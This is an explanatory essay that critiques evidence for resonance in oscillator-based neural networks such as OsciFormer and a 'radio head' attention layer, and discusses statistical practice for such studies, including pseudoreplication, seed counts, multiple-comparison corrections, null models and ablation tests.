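*Oscillators Are All You Need* (Shende, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces OsciFormer, a transformer for measurements taken at irregular times. An earlier model, ContiFormer, lets the keys and values change continuously between measurements, but computing those changes requires a slow numerical solver. OsciFormer instead models them with driven, damped oscillators, whose motion has an exact formula. Attention scores then depend on the average product of a query wave and a key wave, which is large only when their frequencies nearly match. Shende and colleagues therefore describe attention as a resonance phenomenon and illustrate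 this with two small synthetic tasks in an appendix.

In the classification task, each sequence has 32 noisy observations of a single wave, and the network has to identify which of 41 evenly spaced frequencies produced it. Shende and colleagues say they aim to show that, after ordinary training, the attention weights follow the "resonance filter" of a driven oscillator. The query is a sum of eight waves with learnable amplitudes, but they fixed its frequencies on the same grid as the data. One side of the match between query and key was therefore in place before training.

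The keys' frequencies started further from the range of the data. Shende and colleagues drew the starting values from a wide range, and at most about one in six would have fallen within the data's range. If the learned frequencies cover that range, training probably moved most of them there.

After training, Shende and colleagues plot $|H(\omega)|$ for eight keys, using each key's learned $\omega_0$ and $\gamma$. They also plot which keys receive attention for each class, and compare average attention before and after training. These plots are hard to reconcile with the model as described, in which attention is spread over 32 observations. The keys for those observations all share one set of natural frequencies, so no key could match a signal's frequency better than another. The regression task does use eight keys, each with its own natural frequency.

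In the regression task, each signal is a sum of one to three cosines with frequencies from a list of eight, and the network has to predict the signal's value at $t=7$. The code first measures the signal's energy at each of the eight frequencies. The network converts these energies into non-negative strengths $Q_j$ and gives key $i$ the score

$$\alpha_i=\sum_j Q_j\,|H_i(\omega_j)|$$

Softmax turns the eight scores into weights, and the prediction is the weighted average of eight learned values.

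The resonance curve is therefore part of the definition of the score. A plot of a key's score against the driving frequency would show the curve whatever the network had learned, so its shape is not a finding about training. The testable result is where the natural frequencies settle, because training could have left them at the wrong values.

### Where should the natural frequencies settle?

Shende and colleagues show the learned frequencies in figures but don't measure how closely they match the data. Such a measure would need a baseline, because the data's frequencies are so close together that even a random frequency would be near one of them. In the regression task, the eight frequencies run from 2 to 9, with gaps of 0.4 to 1.2. A random number in that range is on average 0.27 from the nearest frequency, and never more than 0.6. The classification task uses a grid with a spacing of 0.63,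 so a random frequency within its range would be on average 0.16 from the nearest grid point.

It is also unclear whether a match helps on the regression task at all. Every cosine has zero initial phase, so a component with frequency $\omega$ and amplitude $a$ always contributes $a\cos(7\omega)$ to the target.

| Frequency | Contribution per unit of amplitude |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.14 |
| 3.2 | −0.92 |
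| 4.4 | 0.82 |
| 5.6 | 0.07 |
| 6.0 | −0.40 |
| 7.2 | 0.99 |
| 8.0 | 0.85 |
| 9.0 | 0.99 |

The three fastest components raise the target by similar amounts, so one broad key near 8 could handle all of them. The components at 2.0 and 5.6 hardly affect the target, so the network would gain little from a key tuned to either. The best natural frequencies for this task may therefore differ from the data's frequencies, and a close match to all eight would need an explanation.

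The regression network's mean squared error was about 0.10, compared with 0.78 for a baseline that always predicts the average target. This is a reduction of 87%; the reported 65% is the reduction in the square root of the error. The network therefore learned the task, but a constant prediction is a weak baseline. The measured energies already separate the eight components, so ordinary linear regression on the square roots of those energies might do well without any oscillators. Neither demonstration includes a model without oscillators or a count of the seeds run.

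Shende and colleagues varied the layout of the oscillators' frequencies on their benchmarks, but not in these demonstrations. On MI, a benchmark with long sequences, accuracy was between 89.7% and 91.8% for four layouts (linear, logarithmic, random and sparse geometric) and 82.4% for a fixed set of harmonics, so the choice of frequencies matters somewhat. The similar results for the first four layouts could mean that training moved the frequencies to good values from any of those starting layouts, or that many sets of frequencies work about equally well.

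A theorem in the same paper makes the second possibility plausible. It states that undamped oscillators with frequencies fixed in advance can approximate any continuous keys as closely as one likes, given enough oscillators and suitable starting states. So an OsciFormer could in principle perform well without any of its frequencies matching a rhythm in the data.

The learned damping ratios in the benchmark networks also give a reason to doubt that resonance explains the networks' performance. Shende and colleagues report median ratios ($\gamma/\omega_0$) between 0.746 and 0.793 for five event-prediction datasets. An oscillator has a resonance peak only if its ratio is below 0.707, so more than half of the learned oscillators have none. An oscillator with a ratio of 0.75 responds only two-thirds as strongly at its natural frequency as it does to a constant input. The ratios in the best-performing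 configuration started between 0.05 and 0.4. If these networks started in that range too, training moved the typical oscillator away from resonance.

None of this undermines the main case for OsciFormer, that an exact formula lets it compute continuous attention with much less computation. The two demonstrations were meant to illustrate the design, and they do make it easier to understand, but they are much weaker as evidence that training produced a resonance.

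### A radio receiver that starts with every head alike

Arola-Fernández, Khadraoui and Arenas (2026), in *Everything in its right place*, also build resonance into attention, but they test predictions that could have failed. In their "radio head", each earlier token broadcasts at a frequency that falls by $\varepsilon$ with every new token, so its frequency indicates its age. The current token is a receiver with a dial, $\alpha$, that determines which age it listens to. When the receiver locks on to a signal, the attention weight on a token of age $a$ is

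$$\frac{K^2G^2}{(Kr)^2+(\alpha-\varepsilon a)^2}$$

$G$ measures how well the token's content matches the query, $K$ is the coupling between the receiver and the tokens, and $r$ is the strength of the signal the receiver has caught. As a function of age, this is a resonance curve that peaks at $\alpha/\varepsilon$. Below a critical coupling that depends on the context, the receiver doesn't lock, and its weights sum to less than one.

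As in OsciFormer, the shape of the curve comes from the formula. But Arola-Fernández and colleagues gave all the heads in a layer the same starting $\varepsilon$ so that any later spread would have to be learned. They also started the couplings equal. In language models trained on simple children's stories, $\varepsilon$ started at about 0.09 in every head and ended between 0.01 and 0.55, with the same range of fast and slow heads in both seeds. FourierQK's frequencies, by contrast, were already spread from slow to fast before training.

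The spread in $\varepsilon$ doesn't by itself show that the heads differ, because different values can describe the same head. Arola-Fernández and colleagues point out that multiplying $K$, $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$ by the same factor leaves the weights unchanged. It is safer to compare ratios that this scaling doesn't affect, such as the coupling divided by its critical value. The median of this ratio was 10 to 20 in the slowest head and 2 to 5 in the fast ones, so the heads did come to behave differently.

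The synthetic tasks, with five seeds each, provide stronger tests. In one, a network had to count up to 15 earlier copies of a token. The theory predicts that each copy adds to the total weight until the receiver locks, after which the total stays at one and the count is lost. Arola-Fernández and colleagues raised the coupling of a trained network by factors of up to 40 and reduced the output gain to compensate, so nothing should change until the receiver locks. The network nearly always counted correctly below the predicted threshold and almost never did above it.

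Another task was to find the previous occurrence of a token and copy whatever followed it. The maximum distance at which a receiver can lock, calculated from the learned parameters, was about 50 tokens for four seeds and 170 for the fifth. On sequences of 128 tokens, four times the training length, the four networks lost about half their accuracy and the fifth kept nearly all of it. The formula guarantees that attention weakens beyond the calculated distance, but accuracy could still have held up if other parts of the network had compensated. The fifth seed makes the result more convincing because the theory explains why it differed.

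These tests show that the trained networks depend on locking, but not that a task requires it. Arola-Fernández and colleagues compared the radio head with other attention layers and found that subtracting a learned multiple of each token's age from its score worked at least as well on longer sequences. The language results also come from only two seeds, and only one for the largest model.

### Do the learned frequencies follow the data?

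The most direct test of whether the data determine a learned frequency is to change the data's frequencies and retrain from the same starting values. In OsciFormer's regression task, one could play every signal 1.5 times as fast. The data's frequencies would then run from 3.0 to 13.5, the energy measurements would use the new frequencies, and the target time would move from 7 to 4.67. The task would otherwise be identical. If the data determine the natural frequencies, all eight should end up about 1.5 times as high as before. A ratio close to 1 would mean that the frequencies had stayed near their starting values. Karypis and colleagues ran this kind of test on rotation speeds when they varied the length of the texts.

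Researchers can also fix the oscillators' frequencies and vary how closely they match the input's. This tests whether matching helps, but not whether training would find the match. Chandravadia and Imam (2026), in *Neural rhythms as priors of speech computations*, trained networks of 256 oscillators to recognise spoken digits, with ten seeds per condition. The loudness of speech rises and falls mostly between 1 and 5 times a second. Networks with natural frequencies in that range did best, and accuracy fell to chance above 40 Hz. Doubling or halving the speed of the speech reduced the best networks' accuracy by about 20%. It would be worth checking whether doubling the oscillators' frequencies restores accuracy on the doubled-speed speech, as resonance predicts.

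They used pure tones for a cleaner comparison. The task was to sort tones between 10 and 100 Hz into ten groups.

| Oscillators' natural frequencies | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10–100 Hz | nearly 99% |
| 1–10 Hz | chance |
| 100–110 Hz | about 80% |
| No oscillation | about 80% |

The difference between the two mismatched networks fits the response formula. An oscillator driven at a tenth of its natural frequency responds about as strongly as it does to a constant push, but one driven at ten times its natural frequency responds only about 1% as strongly. Slow oscillators should therefore barely respond to fast tones, while fast oscillators can still follow slow ones.

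However, the matched oscillators were also more varied, with frequencies spanning a range of 90 Hz, compared with about 10 Hz in each mismatched network. Oscillators spread from 110 to 200 Hz would have been just as varied without being matched.

### Detuning a trained unit

Shifting the data shows where a learned frequency came from. To test whether a trained unit works by resonance, a researcher can change its natural frequency by hand and leave everything else fixed. When the example oscillator receives a signal at frequency 6, moving $\omega_0$ from 6 to 6.6 reduces its response to 43% of the original value, and moving it to 5.4 reduces the response to 47%. With ten times the damping, either move would change the response by only about 2%. The damping therefore predicts how far the natural frequency can move before the response drops substantially.

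A resonance claim also predicts that the network should do worse on signals near 6 and respond more strongly than before to signals near 6.6. The prediction could be more specific for the radio head. In the copying task, the first layer learns to attend to the previous token. If a researcher changed it to attend to the token two places back, the network should start copying the token two places after the earlier occurrence instead of one.

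The researcher should also measure the response curve by feeding the network pure waves of many frequencies and recording its response, instead of calculating the curve from $\omega_0$ and $\gamma$. The measured and calculated curves can differ because units influence each other. For example, suppose an extra spring connects two oscillators that both have $\omega_0=6$, adding a force of 6.5 times the difference between their positions. With little damping, the pair has resonances at 6 and 7, although neither unit has a natural frequency of 7.

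A network can oscillate even if none of its units oscillates on its own. *Training dynamically balanced excitatory-inhibitory networks* reports that the rhythm a trained network produces can be predicted approximately from its connection matrix. *Local Dynamics in Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) finds that resonance can emerge from training without a dedicated mechanism for adapting frequencies, and that it is a property of a particular steady state of the network. Resonance should therefore be measured in the state in which the network performs the task.

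### Removing the rhythm or the oscillators

If oscillators help because the data are rhythmic, their advantage should shrink without that rhythm. Chandravadia and Imam tested this with urban sounds such as jackhammers and car horns, which have no common rhythm. The oscillating networks scored 8% and the non-oscillating baseline scored 2%. Neither learned the task, so the comparison can't show whether the advantage depends on rhythm. The baseline also scored only 5% on spoken English digits, where guessing would give about 10%, but it did well when Chandravadia and Imam supplied the loudness of the speech directly.

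A better control removes the rhythm but keeps the information. Effenberger, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *The functional role of oscillatory dynamics in neocortical circuits*, fed images of handwritten digits to networks of oscillators one pixel at a time. Each row has 28 pixels, so a vertical stroke produces a pulse every 28 steps. They also used a version with every image's pixels shuffled into the same random order, which breaks up the regular pulses. If a network learned the same natural frequencies on both versions, the 28-step rhythm could not be the cause. However, shuffling also separates neighbouring pixels, which makes the task harder for other reasons.

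Effenberger and colleagues could stop individual units from oscillating by increasing the damping, with the rest of the architecture unchanged. Accuracy dropped once the damping was too high for the units to oscillate. They also compared their networks with non-oscillating ones that had about the same number of trainable parameters, using ten random initialisations of each. The oscillating networks learned faster and tolerated more noise. This is good evidence that the oscillating design helps on these tasks.

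An oscillator network outperforming a non-oscillating one is limited evidence for resonance, because an oscillator also stores information. Effenberger and colleagues note that low damping lengthens the network's memory. *Conductance-based reversal potentials in spiking recurrent neural networks enhance energy efficiency* raises the similar concern that an oscillator may do better because it has two linked internal variables where a simple unit has one. In that work, one design change improved performance while the share of units that could oscillate fell from 85% to 26%. A fair baseline for an oscillator network would therefore have the same number of parameters, two internal variables per unit and a similar memory span, but no tendency to oscillate.

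## How many runs and which comparisons rule out chance?

A few runs can produce many measurements. Suppose the invented researcher's network now has four layers of eight wave heads each. Three seeds give 96 learned phases, again with a mean of 0.2 radians. Whether chance could explain that mean depends on whether the researcher has 96 independent observations or three.

### Ninety-six phases but three runs

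The usual way to test a mean against zero is a t-test, which divides the mean by its standard error, $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the spread (standard deviation) of the $n$ observations. If the result, $t$, exceeds a threshold that depends on $n$, chance would produce a mean this far from zero less than 5% of the time. Suppose the three runs have mean phases of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.35, and the phases within each run have a spread of 0.3.

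| | 96 phases | 3 run means |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.033 | 0.087 |
| $t$ | 6.1 | 2.3 |
| 5% threshold | 1.99 | 4.30 |
| p-value | 0.00000002 | 0.15 |

The threshold for three runs, from Purdue University's *Critical Values for Student's t-Distribution*, is so high because three runs give only a rough estimate of how much results vary.

If the claim is about what this set-up tends to produce, the right-hand column is the correct one. Heads in the same run share their data and loss and also adjust to one another, so their 32 phases show precisely what happened in that run but are little evidence of what would happen in the next.

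Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, gives an example of two rats from a population with a true mean of 50, each measured ten times. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a p-value of 0.00000027 and a confidence interval of 33 to 40, which misses the true mean. Averaging each rat's measurements before testing gives a p-value of 0.287.

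The damage depends on how similar the measurements within a run are. If $m$ heads in each of $n$ runs have a correlation of $\rho$, the mean of all their phases is only as precise as the mean of

$$\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent phases. With $\rho=0.3$, the 96 phases are worth about nine, and adding more heads could never bring three runs above ten. A test that treated the 96 as independent would report an effect more than half the time when there was none. The correlation can also be negative, for instance if heads divide up the work so that one takes a large phase when another takes a small one. Pooling the heads then makes the test too cautious.

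This kind of error is common. *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) surveyed experiments that treated parent animals and measured their offspring, much as one might choose the set-up for a run and measure its heads. Only 22% of the studies replicated the right unit, and 46% had pseudoreplication. It happens in AI research too. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) shows that treating its 64 overlapping subsamples as independent pushes the p-value far below 0.05, so it reports effect sizes instead.

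Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends summarising each run by one number and then comparing those numbers. For phases, the number could be a run's circular mean or the resultant length $R$ that the Rayleigh test uses.

Whether to count runs or test inputs depends on what the experiment aims to describe. *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication* points out that repeated measurements on one mouse are a problem when the experiment aims to understand more than that mouse. Similarly, someone who wants to describe one particular trained network needs enough test inputs, but not other runs.

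Many experiments need both multiple seeds and enough test data. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares two network designs that learn to act in simulated mazes, using the same 30 seeds for each. It separates variation between seeds from variation between maps and noise in repeated evaluations. Evaluating three trained networks a thousand times reduces the evaluation noise but not the variation between seeds. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compares activity in image-recognition networks with activity in the human brain. Its results hardly varied across five seeds, but the uncertainty from the choice of images was much larger and left some comparisons unresolved.

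### How many runs are enough?

With few runs, the mean has to be large relative to the spread between runs to pass a t-test.

| Runs | 5% threshold for $t$ | Smallest mean that passes, divided by the spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 |
| 6 | 2.57 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 2.05 | 0.37 |

In the example, the mean is 1.33 times the spread, which is too small for three runs but would be enough for five.

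An even simpler test uses only the sign of each run's mean. If both signs are equally likely, five runs will all agree 6.25% of the time, so it takes six runs that all agree to pass a two-sided test at 5%. If one run disagrees, the researcher needs nine runs in total, and if two disagree, twelve. Passing this test shows only that one sign is more likely than the other, which could be due to a slightly off-centre initialisation as easily as to the task.

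To plan an experiment, a researcher can run a small pilot to estimate the spread between runs, $s$, and decide on the smallest effect worth detecting, $\Delta$. Krishnamachari gives the approximate number of runs needed for an 80% chance of detecting it:

$$n\approx\frac{8}{(\Delta/s)^2}$$

With a spread of 0.15, detecting a mean phase of 0.1 takes about 18 runs. As a general guide, Krishnamachari suggests at least ten seeds and considers 30 comfortable.

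Adding runs until the result becomes significant raises the false-positive rate. Suppose a researcher applies the sign test after six runs, again after nine if the result is not significant, and again after twelve. Each test has a false-positive rate below 5%, but the chance that at least one of them passes by luck is 7%, and it grows with more attempts. *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology* (2026) openly lists which seeds its authors added after inspecting the results. A stricter approach is to test the new seeds on their own.

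### Many tests, and choices made after seeing the plots

The researcher with 32 wave heads could test both the mean and the spread of the phase, frequency and damping in each of four layers, which makes 24 tests. If there is no real effect and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is $1-0.95^{24}$, or 71%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 24 needs a p-value below 0.0021. With three runs, that requires $t$ to exceed about 22, which hardly any real effect could reach. With ten runs, $t$ only has to exceed about 4.3, and a sign test would also pass if all ten runs had the same sign. A wide search therefore needs many more runs than a single test.

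The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it aims to limit the share of false positives among the reported results instead of avoiding them altogether. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last position $k$ where the p-value is no larger than $0.05k/m$. The results up to and including position $k$ count as discoveries.

A newer method, knockoffs, pairs each candidate with a synthetic copy that has the same correlations with the other candidates but no connection of its own to the answer. A candidate counts as a discovery only if it predicts the answer better than its copy by a sufficient margin. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this method to 512 features of a small language model, found with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many candidate features. With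 a target of at most 10% false discoveries, 129 features qualified as related to whether a film review was positive. Enkhbayar describes the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations, but a feature can also fail to qualify because its signal is weak. The guarantee on false discoveries depends on a good model of how the features vary together, and it covers only statistical association with the labels, not whether the network uses the feature.

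These corrections work only if the researcher knows how many tests there were. After seeing a plot of 96 phases, the researcher may leave out heads with tiny amplitudes, look only at the first layer because the lean is clearest there, or test $|\varphi|$ because the signs cancel. Each choice is defensible, but the researcher would have chosen differently with different data. The statisticians Gelman and Loken call this the garden of forking paths, and it can produce a false positive even if the researcher runs only one test.

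The surest way to guard against chance patterns is to explore one set of runs and test the resulting idea on another, with the analysis and its threshold fixed beforehand. In one experiment, *When Branch-Local Shunting Helps* (2026) selected parameters on two pilot seeds and tested them on eight new ones. New runs are nearly always available in a small synthetic experiment, so there is little excuse for testing an idea on the same runs that suggested it.

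### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to identify their emotions. The analysis found activity in the fish's brain. Scientific American's *Lessons from a Dead Fish* explains that such a scan is divided into about 130,000 tiny volumes, and that testing each one is bound to produce some false positives. Even at a threshold of one in a thousand, chance alone would produce about 130. The researchers wanted to persuade their colleagues to correct for multiple comparisons.

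*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that AI research has the same problem. Its equivalent of a dead salmon is a network with random weights, which can't contain a learned mechanism. Researchers have nonetheless obtained plausible explanations of random networks with many popular methods:

- feature attribution, which highlights the parts of an input that supposedly mattered
- probes, simple models trained to read a property off a network's internal activity
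- sparse autoencoders
- circuit discovery, which looks for a small set of connections that produces a behaviour
- causal abstraction, which matches a network's internal steps to those of a simpler algorithm

In the paper's own example, 300 film-review sentences run through a randomised BERT produced "significant" correlations between the network's activity and whether the reviews were positive. The paper acknowledges that a correction for multiple comparisons would remove these. The harder cases are effects that are well above chance but no larger than those in a random network.

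For these cases, the paper proposes a test. The researcher applies the whole analysis to the trained network and to $B$ randomised versions of it. If $k$ of the randomised versions score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the trained network has to beat all of them to pass at the 5% level. With 100, the smallest is about 0.01.

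The paper tried this on three probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks for each. In the first, probes predicted from BERT's activity whether a review was positive. Every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the randomised networks. In the second, probes identified parts of speech, and only the middle layers beat the randomised networks. A random network can do well on such tasks because information about which words are in the sentence survives the random layers, and the probe learns the rest. The paper notes that the other layers may well contain information about parts of speech, but the probe's success there is no evidence that training put it there.

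The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model's activity as it processed their names. Here the randomised networks kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Randomised layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network. The trained layers did slightly better than the randomised ones, and clearly better by the final layers. So the model does develop a better representation of location in its later layers, but someone who compared it with guessing instead would have credited those layers with information already in the embeddings.

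Beating random networks is an easy test to pass, according to the paper. Several incompatible explanations of the same trained network might all pass it. The test also covers only one trained network, so a claim about what training usually produces still needs several runs.

### Null models for learned parameters

Randomising the weights gives only one kind of null model. Four kinds are useful for learned phases and frequencies, and each rules out a different explanation for the pattern if the pattern does not appear in it.

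| Null model | What it shares with the real experiment | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Architecture and starting values | The pattern was there before training |
| Network trained on shuffled labels | The above, plus the inputs and optimiser | The inputs or the optimiser produced the pattern |
| Network trained on a task without the structure | The above, plus a rule to learn | Learning any rule would produce the pattern |
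| Random re-draw with matched sizes | The overall size or spread of the learned values | Any values of this size would show the pattern |

Comparing a trained network only with an untrained one isn't enough, because weight decay alone can make their parameters differ. In FourierQK, weight decay would have moved the frequencies away from their starting values whatever the text contained. Networks trained on shuffled labels would show the same drift, so comparing with them would show that it doesn't depend on the real labels.

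Shuffling labels pairs each input with the answer to another input. The network then has no rule to learn, so its parameters may move much less than in the real experiment, or much further if it memorises the wrong answers. How far they moved is therefore worth reporting. A learnable task without the structure avoids this problem. The invented network predicts a noisy periodic signal, so a suitable alternative is a signal in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus noise. That signal is predictable but has no period. If the phases still average 0.2, periodicity isn't the reason for that average.

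For WavSpA's learned wavelets, a matched re-draw would move each wavelet as far from its starting shape as training did, but in a random direction. Similarly, researchers who remove a few selected heads often remove the same number of random heads for comparison. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* first did this with a single random draw, then repeated it with eight more. The results varied by about 1 percentage point in one language model and by 12 in another, and in a third the result depended mostly on which random heads were drawn. The paper still considers one draw adequate when the effect is small and goes in the expected direction, but a researcher can't know how much the results vary between draws without making several.

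A null model can also be too easy to beat. In *PhysSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) studied networks trained to solve equations from physics, and looked for features in their activity that match physical quantities. These quantities vary smoothly over space and time, and so does the activity of almost any network. Shuffling a quantity's values across points destroys this smoothness, so every quantity they tested easily passed a comparison with shuffled values. They instead used five untrained networks and 15 trained on other equations for comparison, and required a match better than those in 95% of these networks.

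Only 13 of 25 quantities passed, but chance alone would have produced about one. None of the three heat-equation quantities passed, because the equation's solution is so smooth that any network represents it well. The best evidence came from new equations that Patil and colleagues had set aside for a final test. In one of them, a linear read-out of the trained network explained 99% of the variation in a diffusion term, while read-outs of 95% of the null networks explained less than 15%.

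However, a network can pass the comparison with null networks without having learned its task. The networks trained on a fast-moving wave failed almost completely, with an average error of 98%, yet their features beat those of the null networks for all four quantities tested.

In the comparison with the human brain, the null model, an untrained network, matched the earliest visual areas better than any trained network did. Someone who tested only trained networks might have attributed their resemblance to the brain to training.

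Null models can also make up for a shortage of real runs. If a pattern scores higher in each of $n$ real runs than in any of $m$ null runs, the probability of this by chance is one divided by the number of ways to choose $n$ runs from $n+m$. With three real runs, that is 1 in 20 for three null runs and 1 in 1,771 for 20 null runs.

### Circuits that change with the data

Even a single trained network can give different results when the analysis changes. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation for circuit discovery in three language models. Without retraining the models, they resampled the same set of inputs 100 times with replacement and searched for the circuit again each time. This method, called bootstrapping, imitates the role of chance in collecting a dataset.

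The similarity of two circuits was measured as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. Across bootstrap samples of the same data, the average was 0.56, at which two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. With newly generated datasets or reworded prompts, the average was about 0.8. Resampling probably changed the circuits more than new data did partly because a bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the original inputs and repeats others.

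Changing the search settings had much larger effects. In a task where the model has to name a later year than the one in the prompt, two versions of the method produced circuits with 10 and 28 connections that shared only three. Both circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well. In another task the overlap fell to 0.07, but that result means less because the circuits hardly captured the model's behaviour. Their outputs differed from the full model's on about 70% of inputs or more.

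Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap across 100 bootstrap samples is at least 0.8. They tested mainly one family of search methods, and their measure treats all connections as equally important, so a circuit could have a stable core even if its overlap is low. Bootstrapping also can't show whether another training run would produce the same circuit.

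### Comparing only the runs that worked

Training often fails for some seeds. *The Phase Is the Gradient* (Ahmadi, 2026) is a good example of both careful controls and the danger of leaving out failed runs. The paper is about Kuramoto networks, in which oscillators with different natural frequencies pull one another's phases together. Ahmadi trained networks of nine oscillators to distinguish two vowels, and compared learning the natural frequencies with learning the coupling strengths.

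The networks had seven learnable frequencies but 24 couplings, so a difference between the two might have reflected the number of parameters. Ahmadi therefore repeated the comparison with only seven randomly chosen couplings learnable.

| | 7 frequencies | 7 couplings |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that converged | 47 of 100 | 46 of 100 |
| Accuracy of those runs | 96.0% | 83.3% |
| Runs in which this version did better, out of all 100 | 46 | 53 |

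Making all 24 couplings learnable didn't help (83.0%), so the number of parameters doesn't explain the gap among converged runs. But Ahmadi also reports that neither version was better across all 100 seeds, and limits the claim to converged runs.

The reported averages imply that the failed runs scored well below chance (50%), although Ahmadi describes them as being at chance. In the original comparison, with all 24 couplings, the 47 converged frequency runs averaged 94.3% and all 100 averaged 48.9%, so the other 53 must have averaged about 9%. A network that gets a two-way choice wrong 91% of the time has separated the vowels well but swapped their labels. The failed coupling runs averaged about 18%, so frequencies seem to have separated the vowels better than couplings in both the converged and the failed runs. The overall averages for frequencies and couplings were equal because the correct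 and reversed runs cancelled out.

The starting values may determine which label each output oscillator ends up with. The two output oscillators occupy equivalent positions in the network, and in a separate experiment the same 9 of 20 seeds failed under five different training configurations. When Ahmadi chose starting frequencies to suit the network's connections, all 100 runs succeeded. Measuring each network's accuracy before training would show how much of the separation was already there.

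The danger of comparing only converged runs is more obvious in a second task, distinguishing signals by their frequency. Ten of 20 frequency runs converged, with an average accuracy of 73.4%, but only one of 20 coupling runs did, with an accuracy of 61.3%. The averages over all runs, 64.0% for frequency and 52.2% for coupling, are a much better basis for the claim that frequencies work better on this task.

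Selecting successful runs can also create a pattern in learned parameters. Suppose a network learns its task only if its phases start positive, and training barely changes them. About half of 20 runs will succeed, and every one of those will have a positive mean phase. Ten positive means out of ten would be clearly significant in a sign test, even though training barely changed the phases.

Krishnamachari advises researchers to set their rules for excluding runs before running anything, never to exclude a run because of its result, and to report how many they excluded. If the exclusions materially change the results, readers should see the results with and without the excluded runs. In an experiment on learned parameters, it also helps to show the starting values of failed and successful runs side by side.

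### The cost of more runs

Most of the networks discussed here are tiny, so training them with dozens of seeds is practical. The common objection that this takes too much compute does hold for frontier language models. Patil and colleagues trained 36 networks and ran all their analyses on one graphics card in about three and a half hours. If one run of the invented network takes five minutes, 20 real runs and 20 runs with shuffled labels would take three hours and 20 minutes, unattended.

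Good comparisons are possible for large models too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that many null models need no retraining. Researchers can randomise a single block of layers, randomly rotate the model's internal activity, or shuffle the labels that a probe learns from. Twenty such draws are enough for a test at the 5% level.

If only three training runs are possible, it is best to show all three and claim less. *Phantom Gains* (2026) examines methods for training language models on their own answers, and counts how many problems each model gains and loses the ability to solve. With one method, the first seed gained 20 problems and lost 11, which looks like an improvement. The second gained 19 and lost 29, and the third gained 18 and lost 24. The paper reports this range instead of a pooled p-value, on the grounds that three seeds are too few to justify one.

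## Does the network need the parameter to do the task?

Training can reliably produce a value that makes no difference to the task. Suppose 20 runs and a full set of null models confirm that the invented network's phases average 0.2 radians only when the signal is periodic. The network might still predict just as well with other phases. Some state-space models, for example, did as well with frozen frequencies as with learned ones. To find out whether the network needs its learned phases, the researcher has to change them and measure the effect.

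### Four ways to test a phase

The invented network predicts the next value of a periodic signal, and its phases may help it do this. The signal at step $s$ is $\cos(\omega s)$, with $\omega = 0.2$ per step. A lightly damped head with the same frequency weights past values by $\cos(\omega t+\varphi)$ and adds them up, and the total is very nearly proportional to $\cos(\omega s+\varphi)$. The next value of the signal is $\cos(\omega s+\omega)$, so a head with a phase of 0.2 predicts it. More generally, the head predicts $\varphi/\omega$ steps ahead.

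The researcher can test this account in four ways.

| Test | What it can show | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Neutralise the phase in the trained network | Whether this network depends on it | Set $\varphi$ to 0 and measure the error |
| Retrain without it | Whether this architecture can do the task without it | Fix $\varphi$ at 0 from the start and train everything else |
| Freeze it at a chosen value and retrain | Whether the value helps, even if training can't adjust it | Fix $\varphi$ at 0.2, and in other runs at other values |
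| Set it to a new value in the trained network | Whether it does what the account predicts | Set $\varphi$ to 0.6 and check that the head now predicts three steps ahead |

Setting the phase to a new value is the most demanding test. Few rival explanations of the phase would predict that the head's output will then match the signal three steps ahead as closely as it used to match the next step, and with the same amplitude.

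Even setting the phase $\varphi$ to 0 can be a sharper test if the researcher calculates the resulting error in advance. Without the phase, the head repeats the present value instead of predicting the next one, so for a signal of amplitude 1 the mean squared error is $1-\cos 0.2$, or about 0.02, which is 4% of the signal's variance. A rise to 0.3 would count against the account as much as no rise at all.

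Phases also have no natural neutral value, because the numbering of the positions determines which wave has a phase of zero. It is safer to try several replacements, such as zero, the average over heads and random values, and to report the results for all of them.

### Why removing and retraining can disagree

Neutralising a parameter in a trained network can exaggerate its importance, because the rest of the network has adapted to it. Suppose a network has to produce $\cos\omega t$ and has two heads with phases of 60° and −60°. Adding their outputs gives exactly the right answer:

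$$\cos(\omega t+60^\circ)+\cos(\omega t-60^\circ)=\cos\omega t$$

The network doesn't need the phases to do the task, even though setting both to zero after training doubles the output and raises the mean squared error from 0 to 0.5, the same error as a network with no output at all. A network trained with both phases fixed at zero would halve the weight on each head and make no errors.

Retraining can have the opposite problem and hide a parameter's importance. In the head that predicts the next value, the phase does all the work. With the phase fixed at zero, training could find another solution that combines the present and previous values:

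$$2\cos\omega\,\cos(\omega s)-\cos(\omega(s-1))=\cos(\omega(s+1))$$

This is just as accurate, so the task doesn't require a phase, but the original network may still have used one.

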